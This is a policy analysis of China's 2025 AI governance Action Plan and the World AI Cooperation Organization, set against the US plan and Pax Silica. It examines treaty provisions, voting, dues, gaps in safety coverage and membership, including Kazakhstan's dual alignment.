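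Point 10 also calls for countries to share information about threats and develop an emergency response, but the Action Plan specifies no contact points, thresholds or time limits. If a laboratory in Hangzhou found an easy way to strip the safeguards from a model used by companies in thirty countries, it would need to know whom to warn, how serious a flaw must be to require a warning, and how many hours it had to give one. The governments it warned would need to know who could order a repair or take a service offline.

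Another safety measure, in point 12 on capacity-building, is a proposal for platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. A small state without its own testers could then rely on a test done in Singapore or Shanghai. China could also benefit commercially, because a Chinese certificate would help Chinese models enter foreign markets. Whether a foreign regulator should trust the certificate would depend on how much of the test it could see.

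The plan has a gap on open-weight models. Point 10 proposes traceability systems for AI services, so that misuse can be traced to its source. This can work when a company runs the model on its own servers and keeps records, but it is much harder once a user has downloaded the weights and runs the model privately. Point 5 encourages more open-source development and calls for "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities. This provision bears most directly on Chinese developers, since many of them publish their weights, but the plan does not specify what the guidelines should contain. They could require a developer to withhold a model that failed a test for dangerous biological knowledge, or merely to write better documentation.

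The plan does not mention frontier risk by name. The preamble mentions "controllability", and general wording about testing and emergencies could cover the most capable models. But the thirteen points do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, and no provision would require a Chinese developer to test, delay or withhold a model. The drafters almost certainly knew of these dangers. Concordia AI reports that at the same conference Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated think tank, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, said that systems in charge of their own training could go beyond human control. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, reads the plan as treating AI less as a laboratory invention than as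 infrastructure to be spread through society, which may explain why it leaves these risks out.

### The American plan of the same week

The White House had published the US AI Action Plan three days earlier, on 23 July. The law firm Davis Polk counts more than 100 policy actions in it for the federal government, of which about 16 concern diplomacy and security abroad. The American plan could be expected to be firmer, because a president can give orders to his own departments, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to the whole world. Still, the Chinese plan does not specify which tasks belong to which department even for China's own officials, as the American plan does for US officials.

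The United States mainly offers other countries a product. Davis Polk (2025) describes "AI export packages" of hardware, models, applications and standards, which the Department of Commerce would choose from proposals by industry groups and market to foreign customers. In return, Washington wants allies to align their technology controls with its own. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council notes that the US plan includes the threat of penalties for allies that do not, and that it mostly treats partners as customers or obstacles. In its plan, China asks other states to lower technology barriers, share data and treat the UN as the main channel for governance. It offers open-source software, training and joint laboratories, but does not say how much of each.

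The American and Chinese commercial offers resemble each other more than the two plans do. According to Thibaut, the Chinese company Huawei has long sold governments an all-in-one "AI in a Box", often with financial incentives and follow-up training that promotes Chinese approaches to governance. She thinks the American plan rightly copies the product but neglects the diplomacy that helps China sell it.

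One of the seven international headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* explains that the United States would do this by arguing vigorously for its preferred approaches to governance. ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* adds that the government would test Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Thibaut doubts that the United States can counter China effectively in these bodies after the State Department's staff cuts.

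The introduction to the American plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, explains leadership by size: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The plan also refers to "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". Kindleberger's leader tolerates free riders because it values the order enough to accept them, whereas the American plan treats at least some of them as a security problem.

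The American plan is nevertheless more explicit about frontier risk than China's, which sets out an international safety agenda but contains little about the worst dangers. The American plan covers some of these dangers, under headings that include evaluating national security risks in frontier models, investing in biosecurity, preparing for AI incidents, and researching how to control AI systems. Nearly all of this is work for American agencies. The plan does not propose common safety rules that would also bind China, and in July 2025 Washington had little interest in sharing the rule-making.

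Washington later offered some funding to support its approach. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunity at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Days later, the State Department invited bids for three supply-chain agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

### What had happened by late 2026

The Action Plan's UN provisions, in point 11, have been carried out most fully. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the plan urged both exist, though neither was China's idea.

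The fullest account of the rest comes from Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. The 2025 conference launched this centre alongside the plan, so the centre has a strong incentive to find progress. The report's best example is Mazu, a disaster-warning system from China's weather service that was also introduced at the conference. By April 2026 Mazu was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and supported cloud-based applications in more than 40. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited it in 2026 as the kind of project to prioritize because it can bring results soon. Early flood warnings are a real benefit to countries that could not build such a system themselves.

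Much of the other evidence in Yao's report is commercial. Tencent plans to spend more than $150 million on cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. These investments fit point 4, on infrastructure, but the companies were looking for customers and would probably have gone ahead without a plan. Chinese companies would probably have released open-source AI without one too. DeepSeek released its breakthrough model R1 six months before the Action Plan, and other Chinese developers had their own reasons to publish their models' weights. Here the plan describes what Chinese companies were already doing, which makes it easy to report success.

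Work on standards and safety has moved more slowly. A Chinese state institute led work on several AI standards at the International Telecommunication Union, and in July 2026 it called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed only to promote the launch of a joint AI safety network, which would cover risk warnings and emergency response. Point 10 called for sharing threat information, and a year later Yao's report still lists this among the things China should promote.

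There is no sign of a working platform for recognising other countries' safety tests, or of joint standards for AI's use of energy and water. The global data platform has shrunk to cross-border "data spaces" in selected sectors, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). Beijing partly departed from the plan on technology barriers in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on some AI technologies, though Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

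Two more plans appeared at the July 2026 conference. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other government departments issued one on AI cooperation. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists its eight parts as data, computing power, open-source software, applications, talent, standards, safety and the use of AI for good. The industry ministry guided the other plan, on ethics, and promised to work with international organisations to carry it out, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Both therefore have a responsible ministry, which the 2025 plan lacked. But neither Xinhua's summary of the ethics plan nor China Daily's article on the cooperation plan, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), mentions a budget or a deadline.

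The cooperation plan's safety section is especially disappointing. *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes China as again advocating open platforms for sharing best practices in AI safety, in almost the same words as point 10 of the 2025 Action Plan. Beijing would presumably have announced the platforms instead if they had been running by then.

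### How much of it was rhetoric

Critics have good grounds for calling the Action Plan mostly rhetoric. China had already issued a set of principles in 2023, and a declaration and a capacity-building plan in 2024. After the Action Plan, it proposed an "AI+" cooperation initiative at the UN in September 2025 (Liu, 2026, *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*), then issued the two plans of July 2026. Producing a new document every few months can make a government look busy while the hard parts of earlier ones remain undone. Other governments also seem to have noticed that publishing a plan is different from carrying it out. In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries were using Chinese AI products and attending Chinese seminars but had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic push.

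Chinese commentators see steady progress from words to action. Liang, in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, counts "13 concrete actions" in the plan, though calling them all concrete is generous. A year later Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, argued in the state-run Global Times that China was turning principles into more concrete action. They have one very good piece of evidence: Li proposed a new international organisation on the day the conference adopted the plan, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement less than twelve months later, a process that often takes much longer.

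However, the Action Plan deserves only some of the credit for WAICO. None of its thirteen points proposes a new organisation, and point 11 gives the leading role to the United Nations. Still, the plan can fairly be seen as a first draft of WAICO's agenda. The consultancy Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the eight-part plan of July 2026 "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although that plan does not mention WAICO by name. Most of the items on that list were already in the 2025 plan.

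The criticism that the plan is rhetoric is therefore about right on safety but too harsh on development, where China has supplied working systems and is building an institution to supply more. Beijing has moved fastest on what its companies and ministries already wanted to provide, such as cloud services and weather warnings, and slowest on the parts of point 10 that might one day require a Chinese developer to tell foreigners about a dangerous flaw in its model.

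## The World AI Cooperation Organization: its treaty, votes and money

Unlike the Action Plan, WAICO is based on a treaty, which can bind governments. Its founding Agreement covers dues and voting but apparently does not require governments to open their companies' laboratories to inspectors, as a treaty could. China must therefore share control of the new institution, but the Agreement does not limit what Chinese developers may build or release.

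### From proposal to signature

When Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, its main function was unclear. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would set standards for safety, ethics and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). It would also offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

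Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) links the preparations to Xi Jinping's appearance at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025. On 17 June 2026, officials in Beijing said at a press conference that they were speeding up the preparations. By then the emphasis had moved towards development, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO that day as a response to developing countries' call to close the digital divide.

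Twenty-nine governments signed the Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, which gave the ceremony some of the UN's prestige, but WAICO is not a UN body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

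More governments signed over the next few months. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records a second ceremony on 31 July, where Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam were among those that signed. By November China counted 38 signatories.

### Whether the Agreement is in force

Chinese officials call all 38 states "founding members", which makes WAICO sound further along than it is. A signatory becomes a party to a treaty only when it ratifies it, usually with the approval of its parliament or cabinet, and is then bound once the treaty is in force. Under Article 15, the WAICO Agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

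China was the first to ratify the Agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, approved it on 6 November 2026, sixteen weeks after the signing. The decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and attaches no reservations. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, report that three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would push to get the organisation operating, so evidently it was not yet operating.

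On 18 November, Kazakov (2026) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government had also accepted the Agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification. One more state would be enough to bring the Agreement into force, but it is unclear whether a third has followed.

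A low threshold helps a new organisation to start before enthusiasm fades. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is meant to be binding, opened for signature in September 2024, but nobody had ratified it when Magliveras wrote about WAICO in August 2026. But he warns that WAICO's future will be uncertain if it starts with three members and few others join. Entry into force would also be weak evidence that other states are following China, because the low threshold means it could take only Russia and one other close partner.

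The first parties would have an advantage because the Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of dues. A signatory that takes two years to ratify will presumably have had no vote on any of them.

Article 10 opens membership to all states, subject to the Council's approval. There are no criteria, so an applicant does not need an AI law, a safety institute or a good human rights record. The Council can also reject an applicant for any reason.

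Leaving takes longer because Article 17 requires at least a year's written notice. A government that leaves would still owe any unpaid contributions. The delay may stop a government from leaving in anger over one vote, but it would not bind a member for long to a rule it regretted.

### What WAICO is supposed to do

According to Magliveras, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", to help poorer countries obtain AI technology and services, and to address the risks of AI collectively. The word "non-discriminatory" echoes China's 2024 UN resolution.

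Article 3 lists six functions, most of which match a purpose fairly well. WAICO will match supply with demand among its members, help them build capacity, and encourage joint work on science and open-source software. It will also align the members' strategies, rules and technical standards, promote global governance in line with the UN process, and cooperate with other international organisations. No function deals specifically with risk. WAICO could address safety when it aligns its members' rules, but it has no duty to test models or issue warnings about them.

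WAICO would match supply and demand somewhat like a marketplace. A health ministry in Zambia might post a request for software that helps doctors read X-rays, and companies or public bodies in other member countries could offer to supply it. Chinese companies would probably answer many of these requests, since no other signatory has an AI industry of comparable size. The ministry could still benefit, especially if it had several offers to compare, but it would benefit less if WAICO's staff had an interest in a particular supplier.

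Aligning rules and standards is China's best opportunity to lead within WAICO. When governments use the same definitions and tests, a regulator in one country can accept paperwork from another, and a developer prepares it only once. But the governments first have to settle on a common rule. Suppose Brazil, China and Indonesia each require a different label on AI-generated video. They could negotiate a new label, or Brazil and Indonesia could copy China's because most of the products they import already carry it. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese-led standards in practice.

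So far the organisers have given little prominence to setting common standards. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as capacity-building, the matching platform and support for the UN. In November, Guo likewise spoke of practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Either China has decided that common standards can wait, or it has found that other governments are more easily persuaded to accept training and equipment.

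Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, the same scope as the UN resolutions of 2024. This excludes autonomous weapons and military intelligence. WAICO could still work on frontier risk, because a criminal who uses a commercial model to design a pathogen is misusing a civilian product. Models sold to both hospitals and armies would be harder to classify, and a government that did not want to discuss what such a model can do might argue that the subject was military.

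### How the Council votes

WAICO has only two organs, a Council of its members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account. It can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. The United States or the European Union could therefore attend without joining, if the Council agreed.

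Article 7 sets the quorum at two-thirds of all members. Those present first try to reach consensus, which normally means that nobody formally objects. If they fail "after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. A small state's vote counts as much as China's.

If all 38 signatories became parties, two-thirds of them, or 26 members, would have to attend. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, a proposal would need two-thirds of their votes, or 18, to pass, so fewer than half of the members could carry a decision.

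| Parties | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes against that block a proposal if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

The figures in the table assume that every member present votes. Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes in an organisation of 29 members and one vote in an organisation of three. These are possible only if a member abstains and, as is usual, counts as present but not voting. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. With two present and one abstaining, the other could decide alone. He thinks an organisation that small would amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding one.

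This rule gives China no veto. If 38 members voted, China could lose by 26 to 12, and if the only parties were China, Russia and one other state, the other two could outvote China. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, it holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions alone. WAICO's rule is more generous to the other members and is probably China's best claim to credibility in the Agreement. It may also have helped attract signatories. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan wanted technology from both powers and "a say in the rules".

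In practice, however, an equal vote may give members less influence than it appears to. Somebody has to judge when members have exhausted every effort at consensus. If the Chairperson decides this, the choice of Chairperson matters, and Magliveras finds nothing in the Agreement about the role's powers. Until somebody calls a vote, one determined member can hold up a proposal, and few governments would want to force a vote against the host.

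The Secretariat could matter even more, because it will work in Shanghai all year, while the plenary session is annual. Officials who draft the agenda, prepare the budget and decide which projects are ready for approval can shape an outcome before anyone votes. A Secretariat staffed mostly by Chinese officials would give China much of the influence it lacks under the voting rule. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it in the summer of 2026.

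What the Council votes on also matters. A powerful state reassures weaker ones when it can lose a vote on something it cares about, such as its own companies' conduct. If the Council mostly approves seminars and weather-warning systems, losing an occasional vote would do China little harm and so would give weaker states little reassurance.

### Dues on the postal union's scale

Article 9 bases each member's yearly contribution on its class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that sets the rules for international mail. Each UPU class stands for a number of units, and a member's share of the total to be raised equals its share of all members' units. WAICO's Council may also take account of a member's level of development and capacity to pay.

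Magliveras counts ten ordinary contribution classes and one more for the least developed countries. The lowest contributions are very small. *Interim Contribution Unit* (2025), a paper for the Asian-Pacific Postal Union, refers to a Universal Postal Union class worth a tenth of a unit.

WAICO has not yet set its scale, so China's share can only be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 38 members must raise $10 million. China has 50 units, ten mid-sized members have 5 each and 27 smaller ones have 1 each, for a total of 127. Each unit then costs about $79,000, and China pays 50/127 of the budget, or 39 per cent.

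If the Council moves twelve of the poorest members down to a tenth of a unit, the total falls to 116.2 units. Each of the twelve pays about $8,600 instead of $79,000, and China's share rises to 43 per cent. If China then had 25 units instead of 50, it would pay 27 per cent. China's share thus depends heavily on its own class and somewhat less on how much the Council reduces the poorest members' contributions.

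The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) has faced the same kind of choice. The APPU paper favoured a contribution class of a quarter of a unit for certain members, on the grounds that a tenth was too low to reflect the benefits they received and could overburden the members that would make up the difference. WAICO's Council will probably have a similar argument, since many of its members are poor and each will have a vote on the scale.

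Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal union's system. They may have chosen it because it is familiar, since nearly every state already has a class in it, or because it would keep China's share down. China's economy is larger than those of the other 37 signatories combined, so if dues were proportional to national income, China would pay more than half of the budget. That would be a small expense for Beijing, but it would make WAICO look much more like a Chinese agency.

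Under the postal union's system, China could easily be the largest contributor and still pay a smaller share of the budget than its share of the members' combined income. Being the largest contributor would therefore not by itself show that China is willing to bear costs. To pay more than its share, it would have to make extra contributions, such as free premises, staff on loan or computing power for other members' projects.

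### Donations and paid projects

Under Article 9, WAICO may accept money from governments, international organisations, corporations, individuals and other bodies, in addition to dues. The Council must approve any gift, and the gift must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes and functions.

The second condition would stop a company from openly buying a decision, but donors usually gain influence less directly. For example, dues might bring in $10 million a year while a cloud company offers another $15 million in computing credits for members' projects. The offer would fit WAICO's purposes, but after three years dozens of ministries could be running systems on that company's servers, and some Secretariat jobs could depend on its next gift. Officials would then have a strong reason to avoid offending the donor, even though WAICO's functions hadn't changed. The World Health Organization has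 had this kind of trouble for decades because most of its money comes from voluntary contributions that donors earmark for their own purposes.

A cap on the share of the budget from outside sources would help, as would a requirement to publish every donor's name. Magliveras mentions neither measure. When the Council writes WAICO's financial regulations, it could copy the disclosure rule for donors to the UN's scientific panel.

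WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean it could sell services to members, non-members or other international organisations. The postal union similarly charges for some products and services, and has separate funds for bodies that serve particular groups of members.

Paid projects could make WAICO less dependent on China, which would otherwise be its main source of money, but they could also create a conflict of interest. If WAICO took a fee each time its platform matched a ministry with a supplier, stricter safety requirements that slowed deals would reduce its income. Chinese companies would probably be the sellers in many of these deals. WAICO could manage the conflict by separating the staff who write standards from the staff who arrange sales, but it would have to decide to do so before the fees became important.

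### No tests, inspectors or penalties

WAICO does not appear to have any power to test models, inspect laboratories, demand incident reports or punish a member. Magliveras describes none in his account of the Agreement. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often suggest as a template for AI, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to measure material and report discrepancies to a board that can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

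Testing would be the easiest power to add. The Council could create a working group to write common tests and run them on open-weight models without the developer's permission. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western models to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer around the world if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

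Such tests may come too late, however, because thousands of people may already have copies of a model when the testers find a dangerous capability. Testing before release would require the developer's cooperation and, for a Chinese developer, in practice also Beijing's permission.

Without changing the treaty, the Council could also recommend the contact points, thresholds and deadlines for incident reports that the Action Plan lacks. A binding duty to report would be harder to agree on, and it would burden China more than any other member. China is the only signatory whose companies build models near the frontier, so most of the important reports would concern Chinese products. The other members would benefit most, since many of their companies and public services rely on those products.

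A working group cannot arrange inspections or penalties. A right to enter a company's data centre would need the explicit consent of the state concerned, probably in an amendment or a separate treaty. Governments that joined an organisation committed to national sovereignty would be unlikely to agree. Even if they did, inspectors would have access only to China's frontier developers, because the United States has not signed.

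The Agreement lists safety among its purposes, which commit members to no specific action. Its gaps do not prove that China wanted WAICO to be weak on safety, because few governments would have signed a treaty with inspections after less than a year of preparation, and an organisation can gain powers as its members come to trust it. But China wrote the proposal, hosted the signing and had many willing partners, so it could at least have suggested a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

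### What WAICO could become

In the CEIAS collection, Blablová calls WAICO "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks most commentators are wrong to start by treating it as a rule-making body. The evidence so far supports her. When Xi opened the conference after the signing, he promised training, cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. China had introduced one such system, Mazu, a year earlier.

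Even if WAICO is only a container for these projects, it could change how they work. A ministry that negotiates alone with Beijing may not know what its neighbours were offered. In the Council, 37 governments could compare terms and perhaps vote to move money from one kind of project to another. Blablová expects WAICO to benefit China too, by giving it a wider range of partners and a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. She thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents.

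Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, expects more from the meetings and courses themselves. In the same CEIAS collection, he argues that WAICO can have an effect without replacing any existing body. It can bring officials together, train them and coordinate standards until China's approach seems normal to them, and they will then argue for it in more influential forums. He describes that approach as state control of information with little restraint from human rights law.

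The process he describes would be gradual. A telecoms official from a small country might attend a course in Shanghai, take home a model law and use its definitions because her ministry has nobody to write its own. Two years later she might defend those definitions at the International Telecommunication Union, believing them to be her country's own position. None of this would require a vote in WAICO. The rules on participation make this somewhat more likely. SESEC mentions observer status only for states and intergovernmental organisations, so groups like Caster's could be absent when officials discuss how to regulate AI, although companies may help to pay for the discussion.

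Caster's argument is hard to test this early, and he himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful". Several signatories, such as Brazil and South Africa, have courts and civil groups that would resist a law copied from Beijing. Others restricted online speech long before WAICO and would have continued without it. Evidence for his view would have to come from countries that changed their policies after their officials took part.

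Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day adopt binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. It could then take part in the UN's Global Dialogue as an organisation in its own right, and its work would be one of the foundations of any legal instrument the UN's scientific panel might draft. He sees an opening for WAICO because he thinks AI needs global regulation and the UN has failed to provide it.

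Each step of that argument faces an obstacle. An international organisation can normally bind its members only where its treaty gives it that power, and he cites no article that lets the Council dictate national AI rules. If the Council had that power, two-thirds of the voting members could impose a rule on the rest, possibly including China. That would be a considerable risk for a government that has spent three years defending sovereignty over AI. The UN part of the argument is also difficult, because the Dialogue does not negotiate texts and the panel may not prescribe policy.

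His point that no treaty is under discussion at the UN is stronger than his forecast. Because of that gap, even a non-binding WAICO text could become the draft that other governments start from when they eventually want a treaty. It would help with frontier risk only if a Council member first proposed rules on it, and China, the member best placed to do so, is also the one whose companies would have to follow them.

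## Which states joined the World AI Cooperation Organization and which stayed out

By November 2026, 38 states, about a fifth of the UN's membership, had signed WAICO's founding Agreement. More than 140 had co-sponsored China's capacity-building resolution in 2024. The number of signatories is a better guide to support for China, because a government that signs the Agreement risks annoying the United States and can expect to pay dues once it ratifies.

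Attendance in Shanghai is also a poor guide to which states joined. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the World AI Conference that July. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said his country appreciated China's far-sighted vision of AI, according to a headline on CRI's *Cina* (2026), a page from the Italian service of China's state radio. But Thailand was not among the 37 states that had signed by the end of the month.

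### Who signed

The first 29 states signed on 16 July 2026. Dominica followed on 30 July and seven more states the next day, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). According to Cao and Sun, the ministry announced a new total of 38 in November but did not name the 38th state. The table follows SESEC's list of the first 37, which places Russia in Asia.

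| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
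| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Most WAICO members are middle-income countries. Russia, Brunei and Oman are richer, and a few members, such as Mozambique and Sudan, are among the poorest countries in the world. Their political systems vary more than critics of WAICO sometimes suggest. Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal and South Africa hold competitive elections, while Laos and Cuba are one-party states. Vaknin cites a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing that describes WAICO's openness to any kind of government as a feature that could make it distinctive.

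Most signatories already had close ties to China. Nearly all take part in the Belt and Road programme, though Brazil does not. Of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, only India did not sign. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, is more divided. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa signed, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not among the first 37.

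Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei signed despite their disputes with China over the South China Sea. They evidently thought that joining a Chinese-led AI body would not weaken their position there, or that the benefits were worth it. Their signatures are more interesting than those of China's old friends, whose support does not show that China has gained influence.

The 37 member states have about 40 per cent of the world's people, based on UN population estimates. China alone accounts for about 17 per cent, and the other 36 together for roughly 23 per cent. SESEC passes on a higher estimate from a Chinese exchange centre, which says the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory.

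China has far more AI computing power than any other WAICO signatory, but much less than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. Malaysia, another signatory, has many data centres, but they largely serve foreign companies. China's partners therefore bring votes and customers to WAICO but add very little AI capacity.

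### Who stayed out

No G7 or European Union country was among the 37. China did better with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, France, Germany and Italy became founding members in 2015, although the United States had urged its allies to be cautious. India also joined and became the second-largest shareholder.

The difference arises partly because the bank lends billions of dollars for projects on which foreign companies can bid, while WAICO has so far offered training, introductions to suppliers and a say in future standards. Israel joined the bank but has no interest in joining WAICO at this stage. Vaknin's explanation is that competition between the great powers was less intense in 2015, and infrastructure lending was less central to it than AI is today. He thinks joining WAICO could cause friction with Washington and make it harder for Israel to take part in Western technology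 projects. This is a think tank's advice rather than a government statement, but other American allies have probably made a similar calculation.

Many absentees had already joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on chips and supply chains, before WAICO's signing ceremony. They included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and the European Union. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding either, but membership brings a place in the supply chain for the most advanced chips, which China cannot offer.

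India is the largest country that did not join. A joint secretary, who is a senior civil servant and not a minister, led its delegation to the Shanghai conference, according to India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. The magazine says India stayed out because of its poor relations with China and its worries about Chinese influence in critical technologies. India probably also had less to gain than most, since it hosted its own global AI summit in February 2026 and sees itself as a voice for developing countries. But it will find WAICO hard to ignore, because it belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which India's World expects Beijing to expand WAICO.

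Singapore has been more open about its reasoning. It was one of the first seven countries to sign the Pax Silica Declaration (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). On 9 September 2026, its digital ministry told parliament that China had also invited Singapore to join WAICO, and that the government would consider the invitation "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other AI initiatives (MDDI, 2026). The minister added that comparing initiatives one by one was not very meaningful, because Singapore's overall relationship with each partner mattered more.

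Singapore made no commitment with that answer, and by waiting it loses little except a vote on WAICO's founding rules. The minister also said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either WAICO or Pax Silica. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO Agreement. The Philippines and Singapore have joined Pax Silica instead.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

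Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, which makes it a good place to look for Chinese influence. Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reports that it joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and also signed the American statement on AI opportunity. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO Agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that he appreciated China's leadership and that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

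If membership had changed Kazakhstan's behaviour, the change might show in its laws, purchases or votes, or in the standards it promotes. Its AI law is not evidence of such a change, because Kazakhstan adopted it in November 2025, eight months before signing. Alekeyev (2026) explains in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion article for The Astana Times, that the law makes owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content. Since American companies own most of the popular systems, Kazakhstan has to work out the details with them.

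Kazakhstan buys AI from both China and the United States. It developed its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, while its teachers use generative AI through licences from OpenAI. Alekeyev presents this as a deliberate strategy. He draws on Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the power to set the framework in which other states must act, and argues that a country like Kazakhstan can still choose among the options that stronger states have defined.

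On standards, Kazakhstan has worked at least as actively with the United States as with China since July. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary safety rules called the Washington Model at the White House. Three days later, Tokayev proposed taking the rules further internationally. According to Alekeyev, Kazakhstan offers the United States norms and a platform to promote them, and offers China an institutional presence, though China might well have preferred to be offered the norms and the platform.

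Votes cannot yet show whether Kazakhstan sides with China, because WAICO's Council has not been formed. The most prominent recent UN vote on AI, on the scientific panel in February 2026, took place before the signing. It would have been a poor test anyway, because China and most of Europe voted the same way.

The United States may soon make this balancing harder. On 14 August, Reuters reported on an undated draft letter from the State Department to the signatories of the statement on AI opportunity. The draft warned that participation in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership in competing initiatives, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Alekeyev wrote on 9 November that the department had not sent the letter and might still change its wording. Kazakhstan had not commented publicly and continued to work with both sides.

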